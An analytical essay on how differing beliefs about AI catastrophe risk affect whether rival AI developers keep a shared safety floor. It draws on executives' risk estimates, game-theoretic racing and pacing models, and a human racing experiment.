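# Different beliefs about catastrophic risk and whether AI developers keep a shared safety floor

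## Safety floors, and how a developer's risk estimate decides what one is worth

A safety floor is a minimum of safety effort, or a maximum speed of development, that several rival AI developers agree to keep. The developers that matter most are the few companies that train the most capable systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta in the West, and their competitors in China. Safety work takes time, staff and computing power that a rival could spend on a stronger model, so a company that does a lot of it alone risks falling behind. A floor commits all of them to the same minimum, so that, at least in theory, being careful no longer puts a company at a disadvantage.

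In return, the parties get a lower chance of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something close to it, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. People in the field disagree widely about how large that chance is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates ranging from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the view of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that such an outcome is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Someone near LeCun's end of the range will see a safety floor mostly as a burden, while someone near Yampolskiy's will think the protection easily justifies it.

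A developer's *believed risk* is the probability it assigns to catastrophe if development continues without the floor. The *belief gap* is the difference between the believed risks of the parties to an agreement. It is an open question whether the parties can keep a floor despite a wide belief gap, and whether shared evidence or joint testing could narrow the gap enough to matter.

### What developers could agree on

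The simplest floor to write down is a rule about inputs that requires each party to devote a fixed share of its computing power or research staff to safety work. This rule is also easy to game. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably counts as safety work and also makes the model easier to sell, so a company could meet its quota with work it had already planned.

Required tests address the danger more directly. The parties run an agreed set of evaluations before they continue training a model or start selling it, and they prepare safeguards for whatever the tests find. Individual companies already have such rules. *Google DeepMind yöneticisini geceleri uyutmayan iki yapay zekâ sorunu*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya, describes Google DeepMind's safety framework, updated in April 2026, which provides for regular testing of models and early detection of dangerous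 capabilities in areas that include biological threats and cyberattacks. Such a framework becomes part of a shared floor only when rivals bind themselves to the same tests.

A safety floor could also limit the speed of development. Developers could cap the computing power used in a training run, leave a minimum interval between model generations, or hold development to the speed at which safety work advances, which people in the industry now call *pacing* (as opposed to *racing*, or developing at full speed). Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models' capabilities. He also proposed permanent outside reviewers inside the companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says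 No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026). Without someone in that role, the other parties have only the developer's word that it is keeping a floor, although reviewers are not a floor by themselves.

These components do not burden a sceptical developer equally. A developer who expects the tests to find nothing expects only the expense of running them, but a speed limit imposes its full delay however harmless the models turn out to be.

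Writers on treaties distinguish *participation* (joining an agreement) from *compliance* (keeping its terms), and a safety floor can fail through a lack of either. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, claims that nine of the twelve leading AI companies had set thresholds for when a model warrants caution, then moved them as competition grew. Each company made these promises on its own, not in a pact with rivals, but the pattern is a failure of compliance by companies that had been willing to participate.

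### Beliefs about risk and preferences over outcomes

Two developers may want different things from a floor because they disagree about how likely catastrophe is, or because one of them minds catastrophe less or wants the prize more. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart, since in both one company is keen to slow down and the other isn't. But evidence about AI systems can change only the developers' beliefs, so joint evaluations won't settle a disagreement about preferences.

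In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider how much extinction risk a benevolent social planner, an imagined decision-maker who acts for all of humanity, would accept in exchange for the very fast economic growth that advanced AI might bring. With a realistic degree of risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and may prefer not to develop the technology at all if the risk cannot fall to zero. This result changes if there is no ceiling on how good life can get at any one moment as people grow richer. The gains from rapid growth can then outweigh the expected loss of everything after extinction, and the planner may accept the risk, though they would still pay a great deal to reduce it. Two planners could therefore agree on the probability of extinction and reach opposite decisions because they disagree about the value of extreme wealth,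 a question that safety tests do not address.

A company is presumably more willing to gamble than a benevolent planner, because it counts its own gains in full but everyone else's losses only to the extent that its leaders care about them.

### A two-developer example

A small game can separate the effects of beliefs from those of preferences. It is adapted from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher. The post replies to a common argument for racing, which it quotes from the writer Hunter Ash. Ash argues that a side that refrains from building advanced AI has no way to retaliate if the other side builds it in secret, so restraint makes no sense unless the probability of doom is well above 50%.

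Each of two developers either races or holds back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If at least one races, one of them builds a superintelligent AI. The builder loses control of it with probability q, in which case both developers lose D. Otherwise the builder gets the winner's payoff W and the other developer gets the loser's payoff L. When both race, each is equally likely to finish first. Only the first superintelligence matters, because the post assumes that it can defeat or prevent any later one. The post uses the same q for both developers, but here each calculates its payoffs with its own q, called its believed risk.

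Suppose the rival holds back. A developer that also holds back gets 0. A developer that races anyway is sure to be first, and expects

(1 − q)W − qD.

Holding back is at least as good when this expression is zero or less, that is, when q(W + D) is at least W. The lowest believed risk for which this is true is

q* = W / (W + D).

This is the *compliance threshold*, the lowest believed risk at which a developer does better by keeping the floor than by breaking it, given that the others keep it. The developer's belief is q, and its preferences set the threshold through the ratio of D to W. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, and Ash is roughly right. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and at 99 times it is 1%.

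The loser's payoff L does not appear in the formula because the threshold compares racing alone with joint restraint, and the developer does not lose to a rival in either case. Fear of losing, which is most of what people discuss about arms races, matters instead when a developer doubts that its rival will hold back.

Let W = 1, L = −0.2 and D = 9, so that q* is 10%. These values, the three developers below and the arithmetic about them are illustrative and don't come from the post or any other source. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, which would make L −1. A milder L seems closer to the case of two companies in one country, where the loser gives up a market but still lives in much the same society.

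| Expected payoff to a developer that believes the risk is | 2% | 7% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 0.80 | 0.30 | −1.50 |
| Both race | 0.21 | −0.26 | −1.95 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −0.38 | −0.82 | −2.40 |

The floor only makes the 2% developer worse off. An open race is worth 0.21 to it, compared with 0 if both sides hold back, so it would reject the agreement even if it were certain the rival would comply. Game theorists call a game in which both players have this preference a Deadlock.

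The 7% developer is in the classic Prisoner's Dilemma. It prefers joint restraint (0) to a joint race (−0.26), so it has reason to sign an agreement. But if its rival holds back, it can get 0.30 by racing. Enforcing the agreement with a penalty worth more than 0.30 would keep this developer from breaking it.

The 25% developer loses 1.50 by racing against a rival that holds back, so it keeps the floor without a penalty if the other does. Two such developers are in what game theorists call a Stag Hunt, which has two stable outcomes. Both developers prefer joint restraint, but they may end up in a joint race if each doubts that the other will hold back.

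The border between the 2% type and the 7% type is the believed risk at which a joint race is worth exactly zero. With these numbers a joint race is worth (1 − q) × 0.4 − 9q, where 0.4 is the average of winning and losing, so the border is about 4.3%. Unlike the compliance threshold, this border depends on L. Under the post's assumption that losing is as bad as winning is good, the border falls to zero, and every developer with any believed risk prefers joint restraint to a joint race. The border is higher when rivals are friendlier, so developers who trust one another's values have less reason to want a floor. If losing were mildly pleasant, with L at +0.2, the border would be 6.25%.

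If the agreement is binding, the table shows who takes part: the 2% developer stays out and the others join. If nobody enforces the floor, the 2% developer does best by signing it and then racing while the rival slows down, which yields 0.80. Signing a voluntary floor is therefore weak evidence of what a developer believes.

When a developer with a 2% risk estimate faces one with a 25% estimate, the 2% developer races whatever the other does. Racing has the higher payoff for it whether the other holds back (0.80 against 0) or races (0.21 against −0.38). The 25% developer can work this out if it knows its rival's estimate. It then races too, because racing gives it −1.95 and holding back while the rival races gives it −2.40. This is a sensible choice by its own estimate, even though it regards the resulting race as a disaster.

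The 25% developer's risk estimate therefore doesn't affect the outcome, even if it rises to 40% or 60%. As long as the rival races, joining in adds no danger and gives the worried developer an even chance of winning. Restraint from this pair requires a change in the 2% developer's risk estimate, its preferences (it would comply at 2% if it thought catastrophe at least 49 times as bad as winning is good), or the penalty it faces for racing, which would have to exceed 0.80, or four fifths of the value of winning.

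That conclusion assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two, which could well be false. The post's author concedes in a comment that the analysis changes if the loser's AI can also escape control and cause the catastrophe, because a developer that joins a race then makes it riskier. With the numbers above, the 25% developer would hold back alone, and let the rival win, if it believed that its own entry raised the total risk from 25% to 30%. That increase is not large, and someone who thinks that a hurried competitor makes everyone cut corners might easily believe it.

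In the example, only developers below the threshold are tempted to break out of a shared floor. Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI strategy whom the post quotes, saw a wider problem, arguing in 2024 that the temptation to break out would make any arms-control arrangement around superintelligence extremely unstable. Developers above the threshold will hold back if they are confident enough that their rival will too. A developer whose risk estimate is 25% needs to see at least a 23% chance of that. One at 12%, barely over the threshold, needs about 73%. So moderately worried developers depend heavily on being able to check on one another to keep a floor, while very worried ones can keep it despite a good deal of doubt.

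The sizes of W and D are also open to question. One reader objected in a comment on the post that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad for someone who values what could be done with the resources of the whole reachable universe. The same reader added that, for an individual decision-maker, fast progress could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. If a chief executive sees it that way, D may be only two or three times W. At exactly three times, the threshold is 25%, which puts the most worried developer in the table on the line between keeping the floor and breaking it, even though its beliefs haven't changed.

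The example is heavily simplified. Its developers make an all-or-nothing choice, whereas a real floor requires partial safety effort and lets everyone keep developing at a lower but nonzero risk. They choose only once, so they cannot punish a rival later for breaking the floor or learn from watching each other. There are also only two of them. With five or six, a single sceptic might be enough to start the race, or might be too far behind for the others to care. Formal models of pacing between firms relax some of these assumptions, and in at least one of them the less worried firm is still decisive.

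### What the heads of the main developers have said

The real counterpart of q is what people in the industry call *p(doom)*, the probability of doom. Only two heads of leading developers have given figures for it.

Amodei has publicly estimated the risk more than once. In July 2023 he told Fortune (2023) that there was "maybe 10% or 20%" risk that AI would go wrong. On 17 September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and added that he hated the term p(doom), as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. Shontell's *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026) gives ranges of 10% to 25% for Amodei and 10% to 20% for Elon Musk, who founded xAI, but does not date Musk's statements. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had already reported that Musk put the risk as high as 20%.

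Asked on Capitol Hill on 30 July 2026 about the odds of AI wiping out humanity, Sam Altman of OpenAI called them "very low" and declined to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In September he told Fortune that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. He also said that a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and Prothom Alo quotes him saying the same of lower figures, "whether it's 10 or eight or six". He added that OpenAI had not taken a 10% risk and would not, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

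Altman's remarks show why preferences need separate treatment, since "very low" is a belief, though a vague one, and "unacceptable" is a preference. If he does consider even a 6% risk too high whatever the prize, his compliance threshold in the example is below 6%, so he regards catastrophe as more than fifteen times as bad as winning is good. That would make him easier to hold to a floor than the 10% threshold suggests. But his remarks don't establish whether the risk he calls "very low" is above or below his threshold.

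Statements from Google are vaguer and not always consistent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, as calling the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible, but gives no date. In an October 2026 interview with Mint, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he said of the future that "It's not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana". Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) in August that the chance of extinction is not zero and that anything beyond that would be guessing. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Four months later, as Axios noted, he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", again without giving a figure.

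Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has no published risk estimate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, assessed AI companies in July 2025. Its *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) found that Meta's leaders rarely address extreme risks and that Zuckerberg and LeCun offered the strongest counternarrative among the major companies. The institute repeated the finding about Meta's leadership in its November edition, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). For China, the August post mentions only a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to "loss of control" risks, and its author is unsure what to make of it.

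Most people who have looked closely at these numbers would say they have only limited use as values of q.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose 10% to 20% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is among the most quoted, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

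The figures also describe different events. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, draws on the work of forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock to point out that a proper forecast needs an objective measure and a deadline. Amodei's 25% covers things going very badly, which need not mean extinction, and has no deadline. The 10% that Altman rejected was the chance that everybody dies by 2030. Hinton's range covers the next 30 years, according to The Business Times. These figures also don't match q in the example, which is the risk *without* a floor. An executive who expects the industry to slow down in time may quote a low number for that reason, and could still think an unrestrained race extremely dangerous.

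Changing only the deadline of a forecast can move a forecaster from one type to another. Harford reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance that AI kills something like a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. A developer who adopted the 2030 figure as its believed risk would be even less interested in a floor than the 2% developer. One who adopted a figure near the top of the 2050 range would be just above the 4.3% border, among the developers who want a floor to exist but would gain by breaking it.

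Taken at face value, Amodei's and Musk's figures put them at or above the 10% threshold, where a developer keeps the floor if the others do. We can't tell where Altman, Hassabis, Pichai and Zuckerberg fall. This is a practical problem for a worried rival, because "very low" could mean 0.5% or 5%, and a developer at 5% would agree to a binding floor that a developer at 0.5% would refuse.

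## A two-firm model in which the less worried firm decides whether restraint lasts

Real developers, unlike those in the two-by-two example, can watch a rival and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They consider the slowdown that Amodei called for in September and ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow AI research to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

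### How the model works

Each firm picks a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can increase. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

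The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. At or below the threshold, there is no risk. Above it, the hazard (the chance of disaster per unit of time) stays level or rises as the distance grows. The lagging firm adds no danger. If firms pause above the threshold, their existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up.

Until disaster strikes, firm i, with capability A_i, earns profit at the rate

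exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_j is its rival's capability. The parameter α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at a rate r. Disaster ends both firms' profits for good, and this is the only harm they take into account.

Suppose the two firms are level with each other and exactly on the safety threshold. If both pace, they move at speed g and stay on the threshold forever. They run no risk, and their profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so pacing is worth

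P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

times their current rate of profit. If both race forever, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the firms face the hazard. With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, racing is worth

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

If the hazard rises with distance, the racing payoff is an integral instead. Fudenberg and Koh then use the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing the same payoff. Racing and pacing are equally good when the effective hazard equals (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth the two firms give up by slowing from full speed to g.

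### What can last at each level of hazard

When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), joint pacing cannot last. Suppose a firm leaves the threshold and races forever. Because 1 is the top speed, the firm can't fall behind, and it alone determines how far the frontier gets ahead of safety. The danger is then the same as in a joint race, whatever the rival does. The firm's profits are at least as high as in a joint race, because the rival can at best draw level. The firm can therefore guarantee itself at least the racing payoff R, and it will race if R is larger than P.

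When the effective hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both outcomes are stable. Each firm would rather pace together than race together, but it will slow down only if it expects its rival to do so too. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a firm that is slightly ahead and on the threshold. If the leader expects its rival to race forever, slowing down until the rival draws level is worth 0.3396 to it and racing straight away is worth 0.3448, so it races. If it expects the rival to catch up and then pace, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety.

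When the danger exceeds (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. A leader on the threshold that slows to speed g loses profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard while it stays in front. At this level of danger, slowing is worth the lost growth even against a rival that never slows.

In the middle range, restraint is easier to sustain than in the one-shot example. The 7% developer in that example preferred joint restraint to a joint race but would have cheated without a penalty. In this model the rival's reaction is the penalty, because a firm that breaks out gets a joint race and no lead. The compliance threshold therefore falls to the point where a firm prefers joint restraint to a joint race.

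The lower cutoff also falls as β rises. Firms that take more business from each other therefore find it easier to pace together, because each gains more when the other slows down.

### When the firms disagree about the hazard

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms face the same hazard, and both know it. They do not consider firms that disagree, so the extension and arithmetic below go beyond their paper. The extension uses only the argument about the firm that races forever. That firm compares R with P, and it calculates R from the hazard it believes in, not from its rival's estimate. Restraint therefore lasts only if *every* firm's own believed hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

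Both firms believe that staying on the threshold is safe, so they agree on the value of pacing and disagree only about how bad a race would be.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, and the hazard is constant above the threshold. If the unit of time is a decade, the firms discount the future at 30% a year, and their profits grow at 10% a year if both race and 5% if both pace. The lower cutoff is a hazard of 0.5, or about 5% a year. One firm believes the hazard is 0.2 (2% a year) and the other believes it is 0.9 (9% a year).

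| Payoff per unit of current profit, if the believed hazard is | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race forever | 0.455 | 0.392 | 0.345 |
| Pace together, g = 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Pace together, g = 0.85 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.465 |

With g at 0.5, the worried firm prefers pacing (0.400 against 0.345) and the less worried firm prefers racing (0.455 against 0.400). The floor fails because the less worried firm, whose hazard estimate is 0.2, leaves whatever the average estimate is. Someone who pooled the two estimates would wrongly expect the floor to hold, since their average of 0.55 (the middle column) is above the cutoff. Raising the worried firm's estimate from 0.9 to 2 or 3 would change nothing, but raising the other firm's from 0.2 to 0.5 would remove its reason to leave.

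These hazards are a different kind of number from the p(doom) figures that executives quote, because in this model any positive hazard makes disaster certain if the race never stops. Both firms know this, but they disagree about when disaster will come. The firm at 0.9 expects a race to last about eleven years on average, and the firm at 0.2 expects fifty. At a discount rate of 30% a year, profits fifty years away are worth almost nothing today, so the second firm can expect the race to end in disaster and still want to race.

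The less worried firm is unwilling to pace partly because it would lose only its own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted some of society's losses. In the example, the firm at 0.2 would pace if it treated disaster as a further loss equal to about nine years of its current profits. That figure seems low for the end of the world, and a chief executive who expects to live through the period in question might well put the loss higher. A change in preferences can therefore have the same effect as a change in beliefs, as it could in the one-shot game.

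Meeting the cutoff is necessary for lasting restraint but not sufficient. Even when both firms believe the hazard is 0.9, racing is still stable, and they will race if each expects the other to. They may also start restraining themselves too late. If they are tied at more than about seven months of full-speed development above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would take more than fifteen months, and with these numbers they would rather keep racing. Each firm also has to predict how its rival would react to a breakout, which is harder when the rival sees the danger differently and may not disclose its view.

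The least cautious party is also decisive in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In that model, any number of players each choose once how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but a catastrophe occurs if the loosest choice exceeds a critical level that nobody knows. Because the loosest choice determines the risk, a player that is stricter than someone else makes nobody safer, so it loosens its own restrictions to match. In any stable outcome, all players choose the same level, and whether a given level can last depends only on the player that values winning most. Polborn's players differ in their preferences, but a player that believed the critical level was further away would be similarly tempted to loosen its restrictions.

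Theorists disagree about what happens with more than two developers. In Polborn's model, two competitors are the worst case, because in a larger field a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize. It finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, provided the industry's total hazard at a given level of research doesn't depend on their number.

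Differences in belief add a separate problem, because a larger group is more likely to include a sceptic. If each developer independently had a one-in-five chance of being below the cutoff, a pair would include at least one such developer 36% of the time and a group of six 74% of the time. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind can race without adding any danger until it reaches the front. The condition therefore applies only to firms that are at the front or could get there, and there are probably fewer than six of them.

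### A cheaper floor instead of a change of mind

The cutoff depends on g as well as on beliefs. If safety advances at 0.85 of full speed instead of half, the firms give up much less growth by pacing, and the cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.15. The firm that believes the hazard is 0.2 now gets 0.465 by pacing and 0.455 by racing. It will keep the floor if it expects its rival to keep it too, even though neither firm has changed its beliefs about the danger.

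In general, a firm that believes in a constant hazard λ prefers joint pacing once g is at least 1 − λ/(α − β). With these numbers, the firm that believes λ is 0.2 needs safety to advance at 0.8 of full speed, and a firm that believes it is 0.05 would need 0.95. In theory, a floor could let safety advance fast enough for almost any sceptic to prefer joint pacing.

How well this works depends on the assumption of a constant hazard. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, faster safety work has two opposing effects. A firm gives up less by pacing, but racing also becomes safer because a racing firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is stronger, but the difference is small. With the same α, β and r, and with g at 0.5, a firm prefers pacing if it believes that the hazard rises by at least 2.9 per unit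 of distance. That minimum falls to 2.3 when g is 0.85 and approaches 2 as g approaches 1. A firm that believes the rise is 1.5 will therefore race however fast safety advances. Nobody has measured whether a constant or a rising hazard is closer to the truth, though the answer matters a lot for policy.

Faster safety work also requires more resources. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.85 makes safety advance 1.7 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of a laboratory's safety learning needs no computing power of its own and that the other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it. On that assumption, learning 1.7 times as fast takes nearly six times the computing power, so a laboratory would have to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from Gan's baseline of 5% to about 29%. This is only a rough estimate, because the two models define safety progress differently.

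The sceptical firm has little reason to pay that bill, but its worried rival has more. In the example, turning a race into joint pacing at g = 0.85 is worth 0.12 to the firm at 0.9, or about fourteen months of its current profits. That firm could fund safety research and give the results away. It could also try to pay its rival directly to stop racing while g is still 0.5, but it would gain almost nothing, because the sceptic would want at least 0.0545 to stop and the worried firm would benefit by only 0.0552.

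More safety research doesn't remove the need for a limit on speed. In Gan's calibration, three laboratories race through the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three had to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety but could otherwise race freely, the chance would fall to 53.6%. Under a common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, it would be 4.1%. Gan takes the 75% from a published scenario and doesn't offer it as an estimate, so the comparison matters more than the individual figures. It suggests that safety research helps here mainly by making a speed limit tolerable.

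These results assume that each firm sees its rival's speed at once. In practice a developer can work on a model for months before anyone outside knows, and Fudenberg and Koh show that such a delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Below the lower cutoff no amount of monitoring helps, and above the upper one pacing survives any delay. Between the two, pacing lasts only if the delay stays under a maximum that depends heavily on belief. With g at 0.5, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.9 keeps pacing if breaches come to light within about six years, while a firm that believes it is 0.6 does so only if they come to light in under a year. The less worried firm therefore also determines how quickly monitoring must detect a breach. To shorten the delay, Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing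 access to a developer's internal models. Their earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when firms suspect a rival may never stop, faster detection makes it easier to answer a rival's halt with one's own, but also makes it more tempting to wait for the rival to halt first.

### Whether people race less when the risk is higher

The firms in these models compare two payoffs and choose the larger. People in a race may not behave like that, and Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether they do in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people on Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and 340 completed the experiment.

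Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned them more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

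Unsafe play barely fell as the maximum rose, although it should have fallen steeply if conduct follows risk. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The experimenters had preregistered the comparison between 60% and 90%, and found no difference.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people played, and its members weren't quite comparable to those in the other groups. About 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Unsafe play was more common in the 10% group than in either of the others, but the difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. The evidence that the level of risk affected how people played is therefore weak.

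The rules of the game explain some of this. Two players who stay Safe for the expected nine rounds get 59 points each. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, it wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback, even in the 90% group, and can expect about 99 points. A small breach greatly raised a player's expected score at every level of risk, so even a careful player had reason to commit one. But at 90%, a player who chose Unsafe in every round against a Safe opponent could expect only 12 points, and people in that group went far beyond a small breach, playing Unsafe in more than half of their rounds. Their behaviour was very different from the results of an evolutionary model of the same game, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. In the model, Unsafe play is 99% at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest.

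Attitude to risk didn't predict behaviour either. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed payment to a coin flip between almost nothing and a large sum. People who chose riskier gambles played Unsafe no more often than the others.

The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. The odds that a participant would play Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe as after the opponent had played Safe. The evidence for an effect of race position, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of Unsafe play, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated odds of playing Unsafe again instead rose with the size of their lead. Fernández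 Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had failed, and they warn against interpreting them as causal.

If chief executives behave like the participants, narrowing the belief gap would change their conduct less than the two-firm model implies, and showing them that their rivals are holding back would change it more. That assumption is very uncertain. The danger in the experiment fell only on the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would strike everyone, and both players in a pair faced the same stated maximum, so no pair had a belief gap. A company deciding whether to train a model also has more time and advice than the participants, who had two minutes to choose a button and could win £2. Still, companies watch each other closely, and their executives probably share at least some of the participants' habit of responding to a rival's last move.

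*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a group that includes both experimenters, had language models play the same game. People chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds, while the rates for seven models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Most of the models kept to a few patterns of play that covered only part of the human range, though GPT-5.4-nano was more varied. Describing the company's executive in the prompt as highly risk-seeking instead of highly risk-averse raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's measured attitudes to risk had almost no correlation with their play (−0.015). Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory and have doubts about how well models understand the game. In a separate test of understanding, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled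 the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

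## Why a worried developer may also drop the floor

In the examples so far, a sceptic breaks the floor first, and the worried developer races only because it can't stop the sceptic. In several other models, a developer can believe that catastrophe is quite likely, dread it, and still choose to break the floor first, so a floor may not be secure even when every developer is very worried.

### A loss that falls on everyone

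In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) analyses the last stage of a race between two players. He has the United States and China in mind, but the reasoning also applies to companies. Each player must decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual work a person can, or to wait and let the other deploy it.

Deploying costs I. The system turns out to be safe with probability π, and is then worth V to whoever deployed it. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each player D. Tan allows for the second player to keep a share of V but expects that share to be close to zero. The player that deploys can then expect

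πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the player that waits can expect

−(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both expressions. It cancels when a player compares them, so going first is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

If I = 20, D = 100 and π = 0.8 (the values and arithmetic here are illustrative, not Tan's), each player will deploy once the system is worth more than 25. At a value of 30, a player that deploys expects to lose 16, but it would expect to lose 20 if it waited while the other deployed. So it deploys, even though both would get 0 if neither did.

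Players deploy once the system is worth 25, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only when it is worth more than 50. Tan calls the range from 25 to 50 the "suicide region", because players in it deploy although they expect to lose by it. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the value reached 75. A worse catastrophe makes the players' decision more harmful but doesn't change it. If D doubles to 200, they still deploy at 25, although deployment isn't worth its risks until 75.

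However, only the size of the loss cancels. If both players lower their estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.5, the value at which they deploy rises from 25 to 40, because they need a larger prize if they expect to collect it only half the time. Believing the risk is higher therefore restrains them somewhat, but much less than it should, since the value at which deployment is worth its risks rises from 50 to 140.

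### Trusting oneself more than the rival

The loss cancels exactly only if a catastrophe is equally likely no matter who deploys, and the heads of AI companies often suggest that it isn't. Tan cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Musk's presentation of xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Altman's case for American-led AGI as a hedge against authoritarian alternatives. Tan reads all three as justifying moving fast by their confidence that they would be safer than their competitors.

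To represent this, let π_self be the probability that a developer gives to its own system being safe, and π_rival the probability that it gives to its rival's. The advantage of going first is now

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the *saviour premium*. It is the reduction in expected loss that a developer thinks it would achieve by deploying before a less careful rival. The value at which the developer deploys becomes

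[I − D(π_self − π_rival)] / π_self.

With I at 20 and D at 100, a developer that rates the safety of both systems at 0.8 deploys once its own system is worth 25, as before. If it rates the rival's system at 0.7, it deploys once its own is worth 12.5. If D then doubles to 200, that threshold falls to 0, so the developer would pay 20 to deploy a commercially worthless system to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Thinking catastrophe worse therefore makes this developer deploy sooner, whereas in the two-developer game it made a developer more willing to keep a floor.

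Two developers can each hold this view of the other. If each rates itself at 0.8 and the other at 0.7, both will deploy at 12.5, and at least one must be wrong about who is safer.

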